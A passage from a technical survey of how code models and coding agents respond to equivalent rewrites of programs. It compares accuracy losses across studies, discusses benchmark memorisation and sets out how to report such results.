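wide. For a model that gets 99.24% of the originals right, that is under one percentage point. These are the ranges for five of the models, assuming that both versions cover the same functions:

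| Model | Accuracy on originals | After syntax changes | After renaming | IF, syntax changes | IF, renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 23.0–23.8% | 23.7–24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 3.5–4.2% | 0.9–1.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 9.5–12.4% | 3.4–6.3% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% | 15.7–61.4% | 3.6–49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 8.8–100% | 8.6–100% |

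High accuracy on the originals also limits how much of the loss could be due to chance. With *p* as the chance of solving an item, the rerun IF is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} \le 1 - \mathbb{E}[p],$$

because the average of *p*² is at least the square of the average. So the rerun IF can't exceed the error rate on the originals, which is under 1% for GPT-5.2. Ordinary variation between runs of the originals can't explain a loss of 23%.

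Something other than the rewriting might explain this result. In a separate experiment, Spiess and colleagues changed the prompt but not the functions. The new prompt included instructions to track types and name any exception the code raised, along with a different worked example. On 684 functions with their original inputs, none of which raise an exception, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano improved slightly.

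Changing the prompt but not the code therefore makes GPT-5.2 lose at least 23% of its right answers, about as many as renaming the variables does. Spiess and colleagues found that it wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, but they could not explain the other new errors. It also scored 79.6% when they kept the code and the prompt but changed the inputs, which isn't an equivalent rewrite because the right answer changes too. GPT-5.2 scores between 75% and 80% in all these conditions and 99% only on the benchmark as published. The 99% may be the unusual result, perhaps because the model had seen the benchmark during training.

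Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano was more stable than GPT-5.2, even though it is older and smaller. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed copy of GPT-5 and that compression made it less sensitive to small changes. A simpler explanation might be the settings. Spiess and colleagues used each model's defaults, and Gheyi and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 by default does no extra reasoning before it answers. If the same was true of GPT-5.2 but not of Nano, the comparison would partly be between a model that reasons step by step and one that doesn't.

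Accuracy changed little for most of the 11 open models. McNemar's test detected a change at the 5% level in only seven of their 22 comparisons. Renaming lowered the accuracy of all 14 models, by 4.3 points on average, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2. Syntax changes lowered accuracy for 11 of the 14 and raised it for the other three.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) introduce CETBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if two programs always produce the same output. They took pairs of Python solutions to programming-contest problems and applied one to five random edits to each pair, such as renaming a variable or swapping independent statements. They ran the contest's tests on the edited programs to check whether each edit had preserved or changed the program's behaviour.

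Most of the large drops that the title and abstract emphasise come from edits that change behaviour. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recognised 100% of one set of identical pairs as equivalent, but after an edit broke one program in each pair, it detected the difference in only 30.5% of them. This is a serious failure of equivariance rather than invariance, because the right answer changed from "equivalent" to "not equivalent".

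These are the accuracies before and after edits that preserved behaviour:

| Model | Identical programs | Equivalent programs, written differently | One correct and one incorrect program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% → 90.5% | 57.1% → 54.8% | 85.2% → 88.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% → 98.5% | 71.8% → 70.7% | 86.6% → 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 97.0% | 73.0% → 71.8% | 66.7% → 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 98.0% | 90.3% → 86.5% | 24.7% → 27.8% |
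| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% → 99.5% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 0.3% → 0.3% |

The first column of results covers 200 pairs, and each of the others covers 1,000. Every model in the table got all the identical pairs right, so the fall in the first column is the IF. It is 9.5% (19 pairs) for GPT-5.1 and 3% or less for the other models. But a model can recognise identical programs by comparing their text, without understanding the code. After the edits, it has to work out what the programs do, so this IF partly measures how much harder the question has become.

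DeepSeek-Coder has the lowest IF but is the least useful model, because it answers "equivalent" for almost every pair. It would have been rated the best in a test that used only equivalent pairs.

In the other two columns, the effects are small and go in opposite directions. Every model except DeepSeek-Coder did slightly worse on equivalent pairs and slightly better on non-equivalent ones. The simplest explanation is that edits make programs look less alike, so models answer "not equivalent" a little more often. GPT-5.1's 2.3-point drop on equivalent pairs is smaller than the difference from choosing other pairs, since it scored 50.4% instead of 57.1% on another 1,000 unedited pairs of the same kind. Based on its accuracies before and after the edits, its IF on the equivalent pairs could be anywhere from 4% to 79%.

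Asking for reasoning first sometimes made models less stable. When Qwen explained its reasoning before answering, the edits lowered its accuracy on identical pairs from 98.5% to 85.7%, an IF of at least 13%. Without the explanation, its IF was at most 2%. GPT-4o's accuracy with reasoning fell by only one point. Oza and colleagues also paired Python programs with Java ones and edited only the Python. GPT-4o's accuracy on the equivalent pairs was 64.7% before the edits and 64.8% after.

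### Finding and classifying similar programs

Many tools for searching and sorting code use *encoders*, small models that turn a program into a list of numbers. They have about 125 million parameters and take little compute to run. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several encoders on clone detection, which means finding other programs that solve the same problem, and classification, which means identifying the problem a program solves.

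They rewrote the test programs by applying up to six rules on top of each other. These replace every variable name with a random string, convert loops in both directions, reverse `if` statements and write increments in a longer form. Only three of the rules apply to Python. These are the results for CodeBERT, a widely used encoder:

| Dataset | Clone detection score | Classification accuracy | IF in classification |
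|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 77.3 → 51.2 | 97.8% → 65.8% | 32.7–35.0% |
| Python800 | 83.7 → 62.2 | 98.9% → 63.3% | 36.0–37.1% |
| C++1400 | 56.2 → 25.6 | 89.6% → 39.9% | 55.5–67.0% |
| POJ104 (C and C++) | 85.5 → 56.0 | 98.5% → 51.0% | 48.3–49.8% |

The IF ranges are again calculated from the two accuracies. Clone detection has no IF because its score measures how highly the model ranks the matching programs, so no single item is right or wrong. An evaluator could get one by recording whether the top-ranked program is a match and counting how often a correct match is lost after the rewrite.

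These losses are much larger than most of those for language models, and single runs are enough to establish drops of this size. But the test is unusually hard because it applies all the rules at once and uses random names, which remove every clue that the old names gave. The encoders also read at most 400 tokens, and random strings usually take more tokens than ordinary words, so the end of some programs may have been cut off. Checking the length of each variant would show how often that happened.

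A larger encoder didn't help. CodeSage, with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 72.4 to 25.9 on Java clone detection. ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, fell by 30 to 39 points on the four datasets. GraphCodeBERT, which also learns how values flow between variables, kept 78.5% accuracy on Python classification, compared with CodeBERT's 63.3%, but its lead on Java was less than two points.

He and colleagues then trained four of the encoders further on rewritten Java and Python code, so that equivalent programs would get similar lists of numbers. This improved all 32 results on rewritten programs, including those in C++, where the models had seen no rewritten code. But it typically recovered only 30% of the drop in clone detection and 9% in classification. The tests used the same six rewrite rules as the training, so the improvement on other rewrites could be smaller.

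### Writing code from reworded prompts

ReCode's robust drops for reworded task descriptions, given earlier, require success on every version of a rewrite, so they aren't comparable with an IF.

For rewritten formulas, Sarker and colleagues report that the model got an average of 54.05% of variants right. This figure isn't CR either, because it includes tasks that the model would have failed in their original form.

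Adding a step that simplifies each formula before the model sees it raised the share to 74.42%, which allows a rough estimate of IF. If the simplified formulas are about as easy as the originals, the model would get about 74% of the originals right and lose at least 27% of those right answers on the rewrites ((74.42 − 54.05)/74.42). The estimate would be too low if the simplification step leaves some formulas harder than they were originally.

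The loss also depends on what the model has to do with the formula. In one pair of tasks, both prompts give the attraction between two bodies as *F* = 9.8*ab*/*d*². One asks for a program that computes the force, so the model can copy the formula into code. The other asks for the work needed to move a body from distance *c* to distance *e*, so the model has to integrate the formula to get 9.8*ab*(1/*c* − 1/*e*). Sarker and colleagues found that models were less robust on tasks of the second kind, where a more complicated formula probably gives them more chances to make algebra mistakes.

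Simplifying the formulas in a prompt is also an easy defence, because ordinary algebra software can do it without a language model. No similar tool exists for English descriptions.

### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested two widely used commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Eighteen of the tasks came from one project, yasson.

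Each task had three variants, and each variant kept the changes of the one before:

1. New names for classes, methods and variables, about 900 per task.
2. Changes to control flow, such as reversed `if` statements and `for` loops turned into `while` loops.
3. A new order for the methods in each class, chosen to move them as far as possible from their old positions.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, suggested new names, following instructions to keep them close in meaning to the old ones, and updated the names in each task description. The renaming tool skipped names that other software might depend on, such as those of database classes.

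Neither agent's success rate fell noticeably on the variants, and Claude Code's rose. Both tended to explore the repository more, and the amount of text that Codex read varied more from run to run. Drăgoi suggests that agents recover from unfamiliar code because they can read it, run the tests and correct their mistakes, while a model that answers in one step can't. Drăgoi also thinks the extra exploration suggests that the agents rely less on memorised code when the repository looks new. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them directly.

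The study also doesn't show that the agents are unaffected, as Drăgoi says, because results varied between identical runs by more than the effect being measured. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that with only 25 tasks, detecting a two-point difference would take about 180 runs of every task on each version, and detecting a six-point difference would take about 20. The study left out tasks that the agents never solved in their original form, so it can't show whether rewriting would have helped with those.

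The result is therefore compatible with the small average drops in *A Jagged Frontier*. Drăgoi's rewrites may also have been easier to handle, since they kept names meaningful and added no decoys.

### The results side by side

For each study, this table gives the newest model with a result on rewritten inputs. The rows use different tasks, rewrites and measures, so neither their order nor a lower number shows that one model is better than another.

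| Task | Newest model | Rewrite | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing specifications (Le-Cong and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | Natural changes to names, expressions and statements | IF | 27.2% |
| Judging refactorings (Gheyi and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Unused code or comments | IF | 1.4%, against 0.9% on a rerun |
| Predicting output (Spiess and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Renaming | IF, from accuracies | 23.7–24.4% |
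| Judging equivalence (Oza and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 | One to five edits to identical programs | IF | 9.5% |
| Classification (He and colleagues) | CodeBERT and similar encoders | Up to six rules at once | IF, from accuracies | 21–67%, depending on the encoder and dataset |
| Clone detection (He and colleagues) | ModernBERT | Up to six rules at once | Change in ranking score | −30 to −39 points |
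| Generating code (Sarker and colleagues) | GPT-4o, among others | Equivalent formulas | Share of variants right | 54.05% |
| Repository tasks (Drăgoi) | Claude Code and Codex | Renaming, control flow, method order | Change in success rate | No drop found |

The newest language model tested on its own is the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. Drăgoi defended the thesis in July 2026, so the agents can't have used later models, and the table has no results for any model released since then. For several tasks the evidence is at least a year older. The specification results, for example, come from models released in 2024.

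Newer models were not always more stable than older ones. GPT-5.2 lost far more correct answers than the older GPT-5 Nano in output prediction, and GPT-5.1 lost more than GPT-4o on identical programs. Models of about the same age can also differ a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro lost very few answers on the same functions where GPT-5.2 lost many.

### Which rewrites do the most damage

No single rewrite causes the largest drop in every study. Inserting dead code, changing loops and combining several rewrites cause many of the largest drops, but each has counterexamples.

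Dead code did the most damage in ReCode, but unused variables, fields and classes had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 in the refactoring study. The models are about four years apart, and the tasks also differ. In ReCode, the dead code sits inside an unfinished function that the model has to continue, so it can mislead the model. In the refactoring study, both programs are complete and the model only has to compare them.

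Llama 3.2's earlier results with unrolled loops showed that loop changes can hurt performance when a model has to follow a program step by step. Spiess and colleagues tested a milder loop change, from `for` to `while` or back, but averaged its results with those of three other syntax changes, so their figures don't show its separate effect.

Renaming has the least consistent results across studies. It lowered accuracy for all 14 models in the output-prediction study, but raised it for Llama 3.2 on a similar task and for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite in the SystemVerilog study. The choice of new names probably explains some of the difference. Spiess and colleagues used familiar but unrelated names, which can mislead a model, while the SystemVerilog study used neutral ones.

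Even with the same new names, whether renaming or changing the syntax lowers accuracy more depends on the model. Of the 14 models Spiess and colleagues tested, eight lost more accuracy from syntax changes and six from renaming. Nemotron 14B lost 10.8 points from syntax changes and 2.5 from renaming, while Qwen2.5 14B gained 5.0 points from syntax changes and lost 6.5 from renaming.

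## What a flip shows and how to report it

A model that solves a task and then fails on a renamed copy may have memorised the published version. But the renaming may also have removed a useful clue or made the input harder for anyone, or the model may have failed by chance. The failure looks the same in all these cases, so finding the cause requires a further comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison to run | Result that would point to this cause |
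|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run the original again | The rerun loses about as many right answers as the variant |
| Faulty scorer | Score a known correct answer to each variant | The scorer rejects some of them |
| Memorised benchmark text | Rewrite old tasks, and equally hard tasks written after the model's training | The old tasks lose more |
| Reliance on particular names or style | Use new names that are just as informative | New tasks lose as much as old ones |
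| Useful information removed | Compare informative new names with neutral ones such as `var1` | Only the neutral names cause losses |
| Harder input | Write new tasks in both forms, and have programmers try both | Models and programmers do worse on the same form |

Several causes can act at once. Two studies from 2026 try to isolate memorisation, and both leave room for other explanations.

### SchrodingerRepo on familiar repositories

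Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo to find out whether coding agents do well on SWE-bench Verified partly because they saw its repositories in training. To look first for direct evidence of memory, human experts gave each model a task's ID and a few fragments of the issue description, then revealed more fragments round by round. The model had no access to the repository, and the experts checked whether its answers contained details that nobody had given it, such as which file to fix. Every model showed clear evidence of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

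SchrodingerRepo then rewrites each task at four levels:

1. It paraphrases the issue description.
2. It renames the repository's files, modules, classes and functions, using the same new vocabulary throughout.
3. It reorders the definitions within files.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug in an equivalent form.

Levels 3 and 4 affect only the code that the known fix touches. The agents ran at temperature 0 with a limit of 250 actions per task, and the scores on rewritten tasks are averages over three random versions of each. This is the share of tasks solved:

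| Model | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 (renaming) | Level 3 | Level 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

All four levels together lowered the scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single level, at 6.0 to 7.4 points, and adding the other three levels didn't lower DeepSeek's score any further. Renaming also had the largest effect on 144 questions about three other repositories. The study doesn't report losses and gains separately, but the accuracies imply that GPT-5.4-mini lost at least 24% of its right answers and DeepSeek at least 8%.

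Rewriting the repositories also raised the average number of actions the agents took, by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek. For the last two, more than four fifths of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the rewritten one, and submitted the same fix both times. The second run came close to the limit of 250 actions, so some of the failures may come from agents that ran out. Counting the failed runs that ended at the limit would show how many.

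The renaming combines several of the causes in the table. It hides names that the model may have memorised, but it also removes true clues and can add false ones. The recall experiment can help separate these causes. If memory causes the drop, scores should fall further on tasks that a model could recall than on tasks that it couldn't. Gemini had the largest drop, and it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. That fits the memory explanation, but there are no Gemini scores on the other 200 tasks for comparison.

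### Does the result on newer tasks rule out added difficulty?

To check whether the rewrites make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues newer than the model from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. The model solved 17.27% of them both in their original form and with all four levels of rewriting applied. They conclude that the rewrites remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

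I would not put much weight on that pass rate.

It amounts to 19 of 110 tasks. Losses and gains could each have been anywhere from 0 to 19, so IF could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

A low pass rate also leaves the score little room to fall. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's score fell by 24% of its original value. With the same proportional fall here, the model would lose four or five of the 19 tasks it solved, or about 4.1 points. If five tasks had flipped in each direction, the 95% margin of error with one run of each version would be about 5.6 points, enough to hide such a fall. Averaging over several rewritten versions would narrow the margin but wouldn't add tasks.

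The two sets of tasks differ in more than age. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of the older tasks and 17% of the newer ones. The few newer tasks it solved may have simple, local fixes, for which the repository's names matter less.

The number of actions and the amount of input text are more informative than the pass rate. On the newer tasks, the rewrites raised them by 8% and 22%, compared with 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. The rewritten code took somewhat more work even when the model couldn't have seen the issue before, which suggests that the rewrites add some difficulty. The much larger increases on SWE-bench Verified suggest that familiarity matters as well. How much each contributes to the 11.2-point drop is unknown.

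### Program repair and familiar code

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, also compared older code with newer code. They asked models to fix single-function Java bugs. The older bugs came from Defects4J, a widely used benchmark, and the newer ones from GitBug-Java, which collects bugs from January to October 2023. The three models they compared on both sets have training cutoffs in October or November 2023, so the newer bugs were less exposed but may still have appeared in the training data.

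Each model attempted every original and every variant ten times. The rewrites were natural ones, such as synonyms for names, `while` loops for `for` loops, and nested `if` statements for `else if` chains. These are the average success rates for five of the seven models:

| Model | Older bugs | Success on older bugs | Newer bugs | Success on newer bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% → 72.4% | 37 | 68.1% → 68.4% |
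| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% → 61.9% | 17 | 50.6% → 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% → 51.4% | 15 | 55.3% → 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% → 19.1% | – | – |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% → 6.1% | – | – |

All seven models did worse on the rewritten older bugs. On the newer ones, Claude and GPT-4o held steady, but GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by more than it had on the older bugs. With only 15 newer bugs, that fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.074), and so could the other two models' stability.

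Lucky successes inflate these drops, as they do IF, because the averages include only bugs that the model fixed at least once in the ten baseline attempts. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, whether or not anyone rewrites the code. The bugs it fixes at least once in ten attempts will show an average success rate of about 13%, and the next ten attempts on those bugs will average about 6%. StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1% is about this size, so it is not evidence that the rewrites had any effect. The problem should be much smaller for Claude, which fixed most of its bugs most of the time.

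Some individual losses are too extreme to be luck. Claude fixed a bug called Jsoup-15 in all ten original attempts and in none of the ten after the rewrite. If the rewrite had no effect, the chance that all ten successes in the 20 attempts would be on the same version is about 1 in 92,000.

To measure familiarity, De Koning and colleagues used *negative log-likelihood*, which shows how surprising a model finds each token of the original file, given the tokens before it:

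$$\text{NLL}(x_i) = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A low average means the file looks familiar. The calculation needs token probabilities, so it covers only the four open models. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, greater familiarity went with larger drops, with rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.40. Three of the four correlations were significant at the 5% level, two of them barely.

This modestly supports memorisation as an explanation. Conventional code can have a low NLL even if the model wasn't trained on it, and De Koning and colleagues treat the measure as supporting evidence, not proof. For three of the four models, the drops grew again on the least familiar code, which memorisation can't explain. They suggest that models' predictions on such code are uncertain and that small changes easily change their answers.

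Renaming alone seldom did harm in this study, but in SchrodingerRepo it did more harm than any other rewrite. This study replaced names with synonyms within a single function, while SchrodingerRepo replaces a whole repository's vocabulary with words from elsewhere. The models and tasks also differ, but the contrast suggests that some of SchrodingerRepo's drop comes from names losing their meaning.

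Both studies would be more convincing if the old and new tasks were equally hard. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) shows one way to do this. The task is to take C code reconstructed from a compiled program, full of names like `iVar1`, and make it readable by giving it sensible names and comments. Asjad wrote 20 new functions after finalising the analysis plan, so no released model could have memorised them. The new functions resembled 25 textbook functions on seven measures of difficulty, including length and loop depth.

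Asjad also checked how much information each change to the input removed. Consistent renaming kept every link between uses of the same variable. Picking a new name at every occurrence kept only 28% of the links, about as many as would remain by chance. The second change breaks the program, so it isn't an equivalent rewrite, but the check is useful for any rewrite meant to remove a clue. Without the check, a null result might only mean that the clue was still there.

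After the links were broken, the code no longer made sense, but the score for recovered names on the new functions changed by only 0.001 and the output remained easy to read.

### Stability without understanding

A model can therefore look stable because it ignores part of its input, like the DeepSeek-Coder model that labeled almost every pair of programs equivalent. Evaluators can detect this by also testing edits that change the correct answer.

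Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, did so with a framework called EMPICA. It compares a model's output *o*ᵢ on each of *n* programs with its output *o*ᵢ′ on an edited version:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{sim}(o_i, o_i'), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1 - \text{sim}(o_i, o_i')\right].$$

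Robustness tests use edits that preserve meaning, and sensitivity tests use edits that change it, such as negating a condition. A good model should score high on both.

The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, are now old. When they summarised code, their robustness was about 0.9 but their sensitivity was only about 0.1. In one example, negating the conditions in a prime-number check made the check return false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama's summary hardly changed. When they predicted outputs, the models gave the same answer for 64% of the equivalent programs and a different answer for 47% of the changed ones.

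Sensitivity for summaries is low partly because EMPICA's similarity measure can give a high score to two sentences that differ only by a "not". In output prediction, some changed programs still return the same value for the given input, so even a perfect model might score below 100%. Sensitivity also counts any change of answer, right or wrong, so a model that guesses at random can score well.

It is safer to count how often the model is right on the original, the variant and the changed version. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and the changed version always has the opposite label:

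| Model | IF | Changes its answer when the meaning changes | Right on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested directly whether models can tell harmless rewrites from bugs. They paired Python functions with equivalent rewrites that look different and with faulty versions that look almost the same. They scored models by average precision, on which random ranking would get about 42. The best measure of plain text overlap scored 55.3, and seven of the eight open language models scored lower. The exception was CodeLlama-13B at 70.9, but the larger 34B version scored only 46.6. A model that can't tell a harmless rewrite from a bug could easily have a low IF for the wrong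 reason.

### When names ought to matter

Programmers choose names to convey meaning, and whether a model should rely on them depends on the task. If it has to predict what a function returns, the code alone determines the answer, so a loss after a rename is a mistake. But if it has to repair a function called `average` that divides by the wrong number, the name is evidence of what the programmer intended. A model that ignored the name would be worse at the repair, so a loss after a rename can be reasonable.

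Language models seem to use both identifier names and the rest of the code. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) gave every identifier a random name and asked models to recognise the algorithm.

 The names helped, but the models in that paper still recognised a large share of the algorithms without them.

An evaluator can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of misleading information by comparing several kinds of new name. *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses placeholders such as `var1`, strings of characters that are hard to tell apart, terms from another field such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. Synonyms would be a useful fifth kind. If a model loses correct answers with placeholders but not with synonyms, that suggests it needed the information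 in the names. Further losses with misleading names suggest that it relies on names more than on code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work on small CodeBERT-type models in which misleading names did more damage than random strings. A report should therefore say whether the new names keep, remove or falsify the information in the old ones.

### Agreement across variants as a warning

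People who use a model on their own code don't have the correct answers to check against, but they can still rewrite the input and see whether the model's answers agree. In the code2vec results from Rabin and colleagues, predictions that stayed the same after a renaming were right 27% of the time, while those that changed had been right only 8% of the time before the renaming. A change was therefore a good reason to doubt the original prediction, but agreement was weak evidence that a prediction was right, since 73% of the unchanged predictions were wrong.

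Hort and colleagues combined each model's predictions on a C function and its rewrites, by voting, averaging or weighting, to decide whether the function was vulnerable. Even the best method lowered VulBERTa's accuracy from 64.7% to 52.5% and PLBART's from 61.8% to 59.2%. Labeling every function safe would have given an accuracy of about 54%.

The likely reason is that the rewrites changed about half of the predictions. If right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change, a model with 65% accuracy on the originals will have about 50% accuracy on the variants. The variants' votes are then little better than chance, and they outvote the more accurate original answer. Voting can help only if the model is right on most variants and doesn't make the same mistakes on all of them.

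Hort and colleagues replaced the answers instead of flagging the doubtful ones, so their work doesn't settle whether disagreement is a useful warning of a wrong answer. To test that, an evaluator could group items by how well the answers agree and compare the groups' accuracy. Agreement across reruns of the unchanged input should be the baseline, since reruns are easier to produce and can't introduce a faulty rewrite.

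### A model report

This is what a full report might look like for one result, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite under renaming, using the figures from Aditi:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 4-bit; greedy decoding; at most 1,536 tokens; same prompt for both versions |
| Item and scorer | One assertion; right if it follows the format, has the correct signal and value, and its condition is logically equivalent to the reference |
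| Rewrite | Neutral names such as `id_000`, which remove information; one variant per program |
| Equivalence | Consistent renaming; Boolean behaviour only; scorer translates names back |
| Exclusions | `case` statements and 1,243 records with duplicate names or an unexpected number of assertions, all before sampling; none afterwards |
| Counts | 128 right both times, 31 losses, 60 gains, 76 wrong both times; 295 in total |
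| Accuracy | 53.9% on the originals, 63.7% on the variants; change +9.8 points (−2.5 to +21.6) |
| IF | 31/159 = 19.5% (8.8–30.6%) |
| Any-flip rate | 91/295 = 30.8% (23.0–38.9%) |
| Clusters and intervals | 40 circuit descriptions; 95% clustered bootstrap, 10,000 redraws |
| Rerun flip rate | Not measured |
| Sensitivity to changed meaning | Not measured |
| Losses checked by hand | 5 of 31; no scoring errors |
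| Cause of the losses | Not established |
| Per-item outputs to release | For each assertion: program, both inputs, both responses, both verdicts |

Aditi is right not to claim to know why the answers changed or to show that the model fails to understand circuits, given the rows marked "not measured". Measuring the rerun rate would take only 40 more responses, one per program. The per-item outputs would let readers run a sign-flip test, compare two models on the items both got right, or apply a different scorer.

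An abstract has room for only one sentence, such as "After neutral renaming, 31 of the model's 159 correct answers became wrong (19.5%; 95% interval 8.8–30.6%; 40 programs) and 60 wrong answers became correct, with no rerun for comparison."
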